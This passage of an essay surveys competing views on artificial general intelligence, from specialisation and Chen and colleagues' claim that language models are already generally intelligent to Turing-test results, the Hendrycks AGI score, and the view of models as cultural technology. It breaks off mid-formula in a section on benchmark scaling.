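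Measuring only speed, however, brings back the problem that Chollet set out to solve. A system that developers have trained on hundreds of card games will pick up a new one faster than a system that has never seen cards, but its speed doesn't show how much is due to that training and how much to the system's own ability to learn. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave "useful" undefined, although they reject other definitions of AGI for lacking a clear way to measure progress.

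SAI is also a very broad goal for people who want AI to specialise. A system that can learn to beat us at any human task, and at other tasks too, would satisfy many definitions of AGI. The goal is consistent with specialisation only if we distinguish the learner from what it learns. AlphaZero, for example, used one algorithm to train a separate network for each game. Goldfeder and colleagues likewise want broad learning to produce narrow systems, so that the AI that folds our proteins isn't also the one that folds our laundry.

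### Proteins, weather and the case for specialists

They support the slogan with examples from ecology and economics. An animal that can live in many habitats never has the ideal traits for any one of them, and competition drives out firms that fall short in their own market. But an animal has only one body, while a general AI system can use a specialist program when it needs one.

Their main example from AI is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. AlphaFold compares the sequence with those of related proteins. If two positions tend to change together from species to species, they probably touch in the folded protein, and the network combines many such clues to predict the shape. DeepMind trained it on structures that laboratories had measured, and designed parts of the network specifically for the geometry of proteins.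 In 2020 it far outperformed its rivals in a contest to predict unpublished protein structures.

DeepMind's weather forecasting model GraphCast, published in 2023, is a similar case. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next, until the forecast reaches ten days. It learned from about four decades of weather records, and on most measures it beat the leading European forecast based on physical equations.

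These successes show that a system needn't be general to be extremely useful, which is one thing Goldfeder and colleagues set out to show. They are weaker evidence that specialisation caused the success. AlphaFold's rivals were other programs for predicting protein structure, and GraphCast's rival was a simulation built only for weather. Neither competed against a general system with the same data and computing power. Microsoft's Aurora, another weather model, even suggests some benefit from breadth. Its developers trained it on a wide mix of atmospheric data, then adapted it to air pollution, ocean waves and the tracks of tropical storms.

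In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods that make use of growing computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Goldfeder and colleagues agree but still see a benefit in specialized systems, because they distinguish developers' knowledge of a subject from a system's concentration on it. As computing power grows, they say, developers will need to know less about proteins, but a system that predicts how proteins fold will still benefit from working only on proteins.

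The distinction is sound. AlphaZero started with little more than the rules of each game, yet its networks were narrow. But this shows only that specialisation is compatible with Sutton's lesson. It gives no reason to expect the advantage of concentrating on one subject to last. A larger network has more capacity, so unrelated subjects should interfere with each other less, and what the network learns from other subjects may improve its performance on those with little data. Specialised systems used to handle translation, which general language models now do well.

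### What the two sides still disagree about

Much of the dispute is over what "general" means. Hassabis agrees that no practical system is general if the word means able to solve all possible problems. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that humans can learn a wide range of things, which is a weaker meaning of the word. In the passage that Daily Nous quotes, Chen and colleagues treat humans as the standard example of general intelligence, which makes humans general by definition. The psychologist Steven Pinker raises an objection that doesn't depend on how "general" is defined. He finds most accounts of AGI either mystical or circular, since "smarter than humans in every way" leaves "smarter" unexplained.

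LeCun's own forecasts make his position sound less radical. A commenter in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes him as saying that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", and notes that this would meet most people's definition of AGI. Like LeCun, Hassabis does not think that today's models are enough. Fortune (2026) reports that in January he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, though not from models built exactly like the current ones, and said that one or two breakthroughs might still be needed.

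They differ more sharply over language models. LeCun calls them a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence and prefers models that learn how the world works from video. Goldfeder and colleagues add that a model which writes one token at a time accumulates errors. If each token has a probability *e* of being wrong, the chance that *n* tokens are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 1%, that is about 37% for 100 tokens and less than one in 20,000 for 1,000. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. A coding agent that runs its program, sees a test fail and fixes the bug violates the second assumption. The argument is also only against one way of building AI, so a person could accept it and still believe in general intelligence.

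The case for specialisation does imply that a single system won't match the best specialists across most of the work people care about. Goldfeder and colleagues weaken this prediction by saying that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry won't equal a protein specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization", for example by sending different inputs to different parts of the network. Almost any result would fit the prediction with that exception. If one network did equal AlphaFold, they could say that part of it had specialised, even though its users would have one system that did both jobs.

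We can test Goldfeder and colleagues' prediction by looking at how developers trained a system, regardless of how it divides the work internally. The prediction is wrong if a single trained network equals the specialists on a wide range of tasks without further training for each. If the best results keep coming from separately trained programs, the prediction is right, even if a general system decides when to call them.

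## The view that machines are already generally intelligent

Goldfeder and colleagues compare general systems with the best specialists. Chen and colleagues, in their *Nature* article of February 2026, compare such systems with individual people and conclude that current language models already have general intelligence. In a passage that a commenter quotes at Daily Nous, they call the view that not even humans have general intelligence "coherent and philosophically interesting" but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI.

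They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think we can recognise clear cases. Johnson explains that they look for ability in several fields (breadth) and strong performance in each (depth).

Chen and colleagues also argue that a system can be generally intelligent and still make mistakes, as experts do in their own subjects. It needn't master every task, since no person does, and humans are generally intelligent without an octopus's ability to control eight arms independently. Nor must it work like a brain or exceed human ability, which would be superintelligence. They add that companies often base their standard on what would be profitable, and so demand a reliability or speed of learning that nobody demands of a person.

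### Three tiers of evidence

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several subjects, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

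This is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for what we observe. We can't look inside another person's head to check for understanding, so we talk to her, watch her solve problems, and conclude that she is intelligent because that explains what she does. No single test is conclusive, but the evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues want us to judge machines in the same way.

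### What the Turing test measured

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 126 psychology students and 158 online workers. (Benjamin Bergen is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* article.) Each interrogator saw both conversations on a split screen and had five minutes before naming the human. The software delayed the machine's replies to imitate the time a person takes to read, think and type.

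The experimenters counted how often interrogators picked the machine across 1,023 games. A system that nobody could tell from a person would score about 50%.

| System | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
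| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

Interrogators therefore chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a public online test run two years earlier, in which the best version of GPT-4 passed 49.7% of the time, against 66% for people.

The persona instructions told the model to write like an introverted 19-year-old who plays video games, uses some slang and mostly answers in under five words. They also told it not to pretend to know much about the world. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something, they tended to be right. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence.

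The result supports the first tier, which requires only adequate conversation, but it can't support much more. GPT-4.5 had the same weights with and without the persona, and it did better with the persona, which concealed its knowledge. By the same reasoning, its 36% without the persona isn't evidence that it was unintelligent. The case for general intelligence therefore has to rest on the expert tier.

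### Bodies, goals and slow learning

Chen and colleagues answer most objections by pointing to a person, or an imaginary being, with the same limitation whom we would still call intelligent. They respond to the objection that a model has no body by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and by arguing that we would credit an alien with intelligence even if we knew it only by radio. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, finds this inconsistent because they define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric to demand a human skill such as controlling one's movements. Chen and colleagues could answer that moving isn't a cognitive task, but they would then have to say which tasks are.

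On agency, they compare models to an oracle and concede that even coding agents typically act only after a user gives them a task. They think this matters for moral responsibility but not for intelligence.

Critics also say that language models lack a world model. Chen and colleagues reply that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed. On that definition, a system that reliably predicts which of two turbine blades would crack has a world model of turbines, whatever goes on inside it. Ali Hasan, another commenter, points out that this conflicts with John Searle's argument that a program could give the right answers without understanding them.

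Chen and colleagues are weakest in answering the objection that children learn concepts from a few examples, whereas language models need enormous amounts of text. They respond that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. That is true of chess, but most of us would bet that the second would learn bridge faster. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so for him a measure of intelligence should capture this difference between the players. The chess example persuades only someone who already thinks intelligence is what a system can do once it has learned.

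### Could good answers come from something unintelligent?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, denies that performance can ever be the criterion for intelligence. He uses the old example of a table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation. A machine that only looked up replies in it would converse perfectly, but the intelligence would belong to the people who wrote the table.

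Nobody could build such a table. If an interrogator sends four messages of 30 characters each, using only the 26 letters and the space, there are 27¹²⁰ (about 10¹⁷²) possible sequences, and the table needs an entry for each. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin thinks the size doesn't matter, because the example only has to show that good output without intelligence is possible.

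The table does show that good output doesn't guarantee intelligence. But an inference to the best explanation only requires that good output make intelligence likely, and it can rule out explanations that are physically impossible. A language model is too small to store the table, so it must produce most of its replies in some other way. Maudlin says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

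He has a better argument about evidence. An inference of this kind should use everything we know, including how the thing we are judging came to exist. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. If we knew that many people had spent years making convincing imitations, we would want more than a glance. Similarly, when a person answers hard questions without a phone, we have good reason to think that she does it in roughly the way we do. We lack that reason with a machine that engineers trained on human writing. Asking for more evidence from the machine is therefore not always the bias that Chen and colleagues suggest it is.

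Another commenter asked Maudlin whether any performance would persuade him, and he said that output alone never could. His apple example doesn't support that strong a claim. A suspicious shopper can cut the apple open, and researchers can examine how a model reaches its answers or give it problems that nobody had written down when it was trained.

### A score for general intelligence

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, also compare machines with people but reach the opposite conclusion. By their definition, an AI counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over decades by analysing how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Like Chen and colleagues, they leave out physical skills and economic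 value, noting that the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent.

They adapted the psychologists' tests for machines. One question is what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, and another task is to recall the gist of a story. The tests cover ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and a score of 100 would count as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
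| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives this approach credit for fixing the ten areas in advance, so that a system can't pass by excelling at a few convenient ones. It adds that the score measures coverage of those areas and doesn't test transfer to novel conditions.

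The zero for storing memories drew the most criticism of the scoring. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system which retains nothing from one session to the next can be generally intelligent, yet under equal weighting the zero lowers its total by only 10 points. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the simple average with a different measure. If we multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, another standard average, a single zero would reduce GPT-5's total from 57 to 0. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that the total can mislead, and recommend publishing the whole profile with it.

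Developers get around the missing memory by giving the model very long inputs or software that searches stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. In their view, long inputs fail once a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated experience. Someone who judges a system by its results could reply that people also keep notes, but notes only partly explain why an employee gets better at her job over the months.

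David Duffy, a commenter at Daily Nous, compares language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, who have great difficulty forming new memories, and he doesn't think such a deficit rules out general intelligence. Chen and colleagues make a similar argument about Hawking. These comparisons are persuasive for each deficit separately, but each depends on a different person. Hawking had an excellent memory, and a patient with Korsakoff's can walk across a room and decide what to do there. A language model may lack a body, lasting memory and goals of its own all at once, and no human who lacked all three would be a clear case of general intelligence.

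The scores are also old. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% does not apply to the models people were debating that autumn.

### From "general intelligence" to "AGI"

The blog post *Turing cycles* objects less to Chen and colleagues' argument than to their question. Chen and colleagues argue that models have general intelligence and then call this AGI, as if the term were only an abbreviation. According to the post, people adopted "AGI" to mean something beyond ordinary AI, after marketing had stretched "AI" to cover all sorts of machine learning. Chen and colleagues do separate general intelligence from superintelligence, but a reader who learns that AGI has arrived may still picture Commander Data, the android from *Star Trek*.

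The post also describes human-level intelligence as several related abilities, so a machine may have it in one sense and lack it in another. GPT-5's uneven scores fit this description well. One remedy is to report a grade instead of a yes or no. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that Google DeepMind researchers proposed six grades in 2023: "No AI", "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman".

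The same article quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An oracle that waits for questions would not meet this definition, however well it answered them. Chen and colleagues could therefore be right about general intelligence even if AGI in the charter's sense is still years away.

### The claims of autumn 2026

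When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," referring to artificial general intelligence, or AGI (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*). He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Fortune (2026) reports that he once expected AGI to come in one big moment and now thinks it has come in bits and pieces. He was most impressed by Astra's ability to operate a computer, filling in forms and moving between web pages. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, a major OpenAI partner, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

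Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and that he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but his standard is *all* human abilities, while Chen and colleagues require almost all. A few such failures would refute Brockman's claim only if he also meant all human abilities. That month, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote Hendrycks's definition, also disputed that Astra is AGI.

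Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, doubts that anyone could establish the claim. OpenAI has also defined AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans, at what tasks and with what tools. Brockman pointed to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test of adapting to unfamiliar problems, but the foundation that runs the test said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Walsh doubts that any single test for AGI will ever exist.

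OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said it was "sort of" here. Walsh agreed about the marketing, adding that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. The term has also had legal significance. Under an agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI updated in October 2025, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI would affect Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, and a panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. A company president's personal opinion at a press briefing doesn't require such verification. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* asks how the panel could decide.

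### New mathematics and the superhuman tier

Chen and colleagues didn't claim that the models available in February had reached the superhuman tier. OpenAI has since offered what may be the best evidence that a model has. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They include work on the Riemann zeta function, which is closely related to the distribution of prime numbers, and a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry.

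Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A checked proof is very strong evidence that the theorem follows from the axioms. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the Lean version states the same theorem as the manuscript and judge whether the theorem matters. OpenAI says the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

If the major results hold up, a machine will have solved problems that had defeated specialists, which is more impressive than high marks on FrontierMath, a benchmark whose creators already know the answers. This may still not amount to a revolution in mathematics. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Demis Hassabis said in January, before the release, that AI would have to come up with breakthrough conjectures of its own, which he considers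 much harder than solving existing ones. The manuscripts also come from one field, so they show great depth but provide little evidence of breadth. Chen and colleagues don't require superhuman achievement for general intelligence, so their conclusion would still stand if half of the proofs failed.

### Forecasts from those still waiting

Among people who think AGI is still to come, forecasts made or renewed in recent months range from a couple of years to a quarter of a century. Adam Khoja, who co-wrote Hendrycks's definition, gives a 50% chance that a model will score at least 95 on it by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. He first published this forecast in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) and later said that newer models had made him more confident in it. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the collective estimate in July 2026 for the first general AI system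 was October 2032. Hassabis's January estimate of five to ten years is for a system with every human cognitive ability, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. The most distant date comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and put the date, if it happens, at 2050. To count as AGI in the survey, a system must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from different definitions of AGI.

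## The view that large models transmit human culture and do not think

In *Science* in March 2025, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued that large models of text, images and sound belong in the same category as writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, because they let people use what others have learned and recorded. On this view, a large model, like a library, is not the kind of thing that becomes a superintelligent agent. The four reject the usual assumption in forecasts of AGI that language models are early versions of it.

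People pass on every technology, including the recipe for cement, but Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, calls a technology cultural only if it changes how people pass things on, as printing did. A social technology organises relations among people who may never meet, as a market does for buyers and sellers. According to the thesis, large models do both. When someone asks a chatbot for a job application letter, the software draws on thousands of letters by earlier applicants, on handbooks about job-hunting and on the judgements of the people who rated the model's answers, so the user is also dealing indirectly with all of these people.

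The literary scholar Ted Underwood considers the view that large models transmit human culture somewhat more positive than dismissing them as "parrots". Farrell and colleagues think comparing models to print makes them seem more important, since print played a large part in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution.

They also explain why so many people see AI as an agent. Storytellers have always passed on knowledge through invented characters such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit, and chatbots are the latest of these. Gopnik makes a similar point with folk tales. In remarks published by the John Templeton Foundation, she says people talk about AI as if it were a golem, the clay figure that comes to life and gets out of control. She prefers the story of stone soup, which also appears in The Humanist Review's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026). A traveller offers to make soup from a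 stone, and the villagers add carrots, onions and meat until it tastes very good. In this comparison, the algorithm is the stone and people supplied the other ingredients.

### What a summary leaves out

Farrell and Shalizi develop the social half of the thesis in *AI as Social Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in May 2026. They start from Herbert Simon, a political scientist who helped write the General Problem Solver. Simon held that people can process only a little information about a complicated world and need institutions to simplify it. Farrell and Shalizi call this kind of simplification a coarse-graining, a reduced description that keeps some features of a thing and discards the rest. It is lossy, because nobody can reconstruct the original from it.

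A price is a good example. Suppose a mine floods and the price of tin rises from $30 to $36 a kilo. The manager of a canning factory needs only the new price to decide to use less tin. But she can't tell from the price that a flood caused the rise, since a strike at a port could have had the same effect. The price also omits any harm that nobody pays for, such as the mine's pollution of a river.

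When a coarse-graining discards information, some people can profit at the expense of others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, dealers sorted grain into grades so that buyers could order it without inspecting it. Suppose the top grade required a quality score of at least 60. The owner of a grain elevator buys 100 bushels that score 66 for a dollar each and 50 bushels that score 48 for 80 cents each. Mixed together, the 150 bushels score 60, so they all sell as top grade for a dollar each. The owner gains $10, while the farmers who brought the better grain get nothing for its extra quality. Farmers at the time felt robbed by this mixing, but they had trouble organising against a system that looked purely technical.

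Farrell and Shalizi describe a language model as a coarse-graining of its training text, meaning a summary that discards detail. A price is also a summary of this kind, but a language model can be used to answer questions and turn a plain argument into a flowery one. It is also harder to inspect than a census form. Anyone can read the form's categories and see which groups it lumps together, while the categories inside a neural network may match no human concept.

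Like other statistical models, a language model achieves good average performance partly by doing worse in rare cases. Suppose a benefits office receives 100 applications that look alike to its model, but five should be rejected because of a detail the model has dropped. The model is most accurate if it approves all 100, which makes it right 95% of the time but wrong in all five unusual cases. A human clerk handling one of those five might notice something odd and rethink the rule. In a passage that Farrell and Shalizi quote, the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein argue that an algorithm just applies its existing rule, sometimes with great confidence.

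However, a model that kept the missing detail could tell the two kinds of application apart, and developers have good reason to build models that keep more of it. Farrell and Shalizi are right that some loss is inevitable, but they also say that humans and even macaques rely on coarse-grainings. Losing detail therefore can't be what separates a cultural technology from something that thinks.

They have a different argument against the idea that AGI will replace bureaucracy. Officials constantly weigh goals that have no common measure, such as helping the unemployed at once and spending in ways that revive the economy, and more intelligence doesn't supply one. This argument would apply equally to a machine that did think, so it is about the limits of what intelligence can settle. To show why it matters, they report that after the 2024 election one of them asked a person close to Elon Musk's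 DOGE project, which sought large cuts to the American government, whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that AGI would arrive in 2026 and that most of the jobs would have to go then anyway.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to have large social effects, but Farrell points out in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, from his newsletter Programmable Mutter, that they offer few specific arguments about what those effects will be. Comparing models with older institutions suggests some possibilities. For example, Farrell and colleagues think models may make culture more uniform, because they work best on whatever is common in their training data. Developers might counteract this by building several models with different perspectives and having them debate one another.

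### Stored intellect

Shalizi argues in statistical terms that models don't think. Training on text fits a model to a distribution, which records how probable each sequence of words is. A prompt selects the part of the distribution that the output comes from. The model can respond to a prompt that appears in no document because it treats similar contexts alike. For example, even if nobody has ever written an application to keep the lighthouse on a certain island, the model can combine the pattern of application letters with what people have written about lighthouses. Shalizi calls this information retrieval, which he expands to "information retrieval and synthesis" in his talk *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026).

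Shalizi borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a living person and dies with her, and intellect, which is intelligence stored in shared symbols, rules and habits. Inventing the alphabet took great intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it have learned to use it. Much of intellect consists of formulas, such as the standard order in which scientists in a given field arrange their papers so that readers can find the methods quickly. He thinks large models have learned nearly all of these formulas, so they give people access to stored intellect and not to creative intelligence. Farrell similarly likens models to storytelling traditions, from which each teller draws material for a particular tale, in Programmable Mutter's *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung*.

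Researchers with access to a model and its training text can trace an output back to the documents that influenced it most. Shalizi takes this as support for the retrieval view. But knowing where the material came from doesn't settle what the model did with it. A historian's footnotes also show where her material came from, and nobody concludes from them that she didn't think.

Shalizi also denies that models reason or plan, or that they have goals even in the way a thermostat does. The claim about goals is harder to defend for a coding agent, which keeps repairing a program until its tests pass, much as a thermostat keeps the heating on until the room is warm. Shalizi could reply that this goal belongs to the whole system, including the user who set it, and that the model only produces text, but his claim would then be about only one component of that system.

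### Gopnik's kinds of intelligence

In Preposterous Universe's *Alison Gopnik on Children, AI, and Modes of Thinking*, a March 2025 podcast interview, Gopnik rejects the idea that intelligence is "one magic thing" that children have less of than adults. She thinks there are several kinds of intelligence, and that being good at one means being worse at the others.

The abstract of Alison Gopnik's talk in Wonderfest's *Three Intelligences* separates exploitation, the pursuit of goals and resources, from exploration, the search for information about the world. The two can compete. Suppose a known path leads to six berries a day, and an untried path leads to either ten a day or none, with equal probability. Someone with one day left should take the known path, because the untried one yields five berries on average. Someone with ten days should try the new path first. She collects 100 berries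 if it is good, and 54 if she finds nothing and switches to the known path after a day. That averages 77, compared with 60 for staying on the known path. Gopnik associates exploration with childhood, when people have the most time left to use what they find and adults feed them while they look.

She also takes the idea of empowerment from AI research. UCTV's *Three Ages, Three Ways of Thinking* explains it as strengthening the link between what you do and what happens next, while keeping a wide range of actions available. AI researchers measure it in bits. If a toy has four buttons that each make a different sound, a child can choose among four outcomes, and her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If all the buttons make the same sound, or the sounds are random, her choice has no effect and her empowerment is zero.

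People can also empower others, and Gopnik sees this as the special strength of older people, who care for and teach children. In Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Care as a Distinct Intelligence* (2026), she calls care a "distinct form of intelligence". In a lecture released by UC Berkeley News (2026) in April, she adds that a machine with the same kind of intelligence as humans would have to develop over time and receive care from people or other intelligent agents.

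In her view, large models instead transmit what people already know. She grants that transmission matters, but in a passage Wladawsky-Berger quotes, she says that imitating earlier generations would be pointless if each generation didn't also innovate.

Current systems don't fit this division neatly. Reinforcement learning trains a model to pursue reward, which is exploitation, and a model that tries many solutions to a problem during training is exploring in a limited way. Her claim about care is compatible with the view of Chen and colleagues, because she describes what humanlike intelligence would require, while they ask only whether a system can do what people can do, regardless of how it gained the ability.

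### Comparing models with children

Gopnik bases her view of models partly on experiments, including two that she, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy describe in "Transmission Versus Truth". A library passes on errors as faithfully as facts, but a child can find out that a belief is false by testing it.

In one experiment, participants had to choose an object to reach a goal without the usual tool. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, they could choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove. Only the teapot would work, because its round base can be traced. The researchers also asked which object goes best with a compass, and the right answer was the ruler. Young children and adults did well on both questions. The language models, which included GPT-4, were nearly as good as people at identifying objects that belong together, but worse at choosing one that would work as a substitute. The thesis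 predicts this pattern, because people often write about rulers and compasses together but seldom about tracing a teapot to draw a circle.

The other experiment tested causal learning with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when someone puts the right blocks, or blickets, on it. In Gopnik's account, which Wladawsky-Berger quotes, four-year-olds saw on-screen machines that lit up for some combinations of virtual blocks but not for others, and the rules varied between machines. If neither block A nor block B lights a machine alone but the two together do, the child can rule out the idea that one blicket is enough. Children worked out such rules from a few observations, but language models given written descriptions of the events generally failed.

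The comparison was not quite equal, because the children could watch the machine and try things out, while the models had only a written description. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, before developers made much use of reinforcement learning on problems that a program can check, so the results don't show how a model from 2025 or 2026 would do. Asking a new model the published questions wouldn't settle the matter, since the answers were published years ago and are probably in its training data. A fair repetition would need new objects and machines, and would let the model choose which blocks to try. ARC-AGI-3, the test that Brockman cited for Astra, comes closer because its problems are unfamiliar, but it doesn't compare models with four-year-olds.

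### Results that nobody had written down

Mathematics is a harder case for the thesis, because AI has reportedly helped solve problems whose solutions nobody could have looked up. The Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math’s Biggest Conference* (2026) reports that a 23-year-old recently used ChatGPT to solve one of the hundreds of problems Paul Erdős left unsolved. The problem had been open for 60 years, and the solution took just over 80 minutes. Quanta Magazine's *What Is Math For in the Age of AI?* (2026) reports that AI systems have in a few cases solved problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades. The manuscripts that OpenAI released in October may add more.

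New results don't by themselves refute Farrell and colleagues, who expected models to reveal patterns that no single person had noticed. A library can also contain undiscovered knowledge. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, to unusually thick blood. Other papers showed that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. Few people read both, and Swanson suggested that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients. The evidence was already in the library, but somebody had to put it together, and when a model makes a connection like this, the software does what Swanson did.

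Reinforcement learning moves a model further from the human text it was trained on. Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and a model trained only on text chooses the right step one time in ten. It would find the whole proof about once in ten billion attempts. If reinforcement learning on easier problems raises the chance for each step to nine in ten, the model would find the proof about 35% of the time. The model is now more likely to choose steps that have worked than the ones people write most often, though each step may still resemble something in a textbook.

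Neither the *Science* article nor *AI as Social Technology* answers this case directly. Farrell and colleagues mention models that write out a "chain of thought", but add only that these regularly start from a dialogue with a human user. Farrell and Shalizi focus on social uses and say that this downplays scientific ones, such as protein folding. Shalizi comes closest to an answer in a footnote, where he says that developers can deliberately "tilt" a model away from the distribution of its training text, and that the possibilities are huge. But his argument that models are retrieval systems starts from the premise that training reproduces that distribution, so it applies less the more developers tilt the model.

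Terence Tao offers some support for the thesis. In the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he attributes AI's success to "very mature theories and textbooks". If he is right, models should do much worse in young fields with little written material, which researchers could test. But human mathematicians also learn from textbooks, so depending on them doesn't show that a system can't think.

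A researcher interviewed by Nautilus argues that the systems that prove long-standing theorems are no longer just language models, because developers have connected them to software for formal, step-by-step reasoning. If the thesis were only about language models in isolation, these proofs would not count against it, but it would then have little bearing on the systems people use.

A cultural technology might also think. A schoolteacher passing on other people's discoveries may also solve a problem that isn't in the book. Farrell and colleagues have a strong case that large models pass on culture, but this doesn't establish that the models do nothing more. Their claim that scaling won't turn models into agents is about adding data and computing power to existing designs, so success from a different kind of training doesn't contradict it. They also accept that an artificial system could in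 principle form and revise its own picture of the world, since human brains do. The mathematical results are only partial evidence of that ability, because a mathematician can check a proof against axioms that people have already chosen. A four-year-old with a blicket machine has no axioms and has to discover how it works by trying it.

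## Whether abilities rise together in one system

Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best results to keep coming from systems that concentrate on one kind of task, while Chen and colleagues think a single model already has enough breadth to count as generally intelligent. The future of specialized systems depends a good deal on whether improving a model at one task also improves it at others. If it does, a model that gets better at mathematics will also get better at planning a trip or reading a contract, and one system could cover most work. If each ability needs its own training, every addition raises the developer's costs, and specialized systems may continue to perform better.

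In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a common factor, *g*, to explain it. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. They found it, and models with more weights tended to score higher on the common factor, with diminishing returns. "General" here describes how scores go together, so a general factor can lie behind a weak model's scores as well as a strong model's. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, as when a pupil does well in every subject because she went to a good school.

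### One score for many tests

Most benchmarks are useful only briefly, since early models all score near zero and later ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put models and tests on a single scale. They assume that a model's expected score on a test is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

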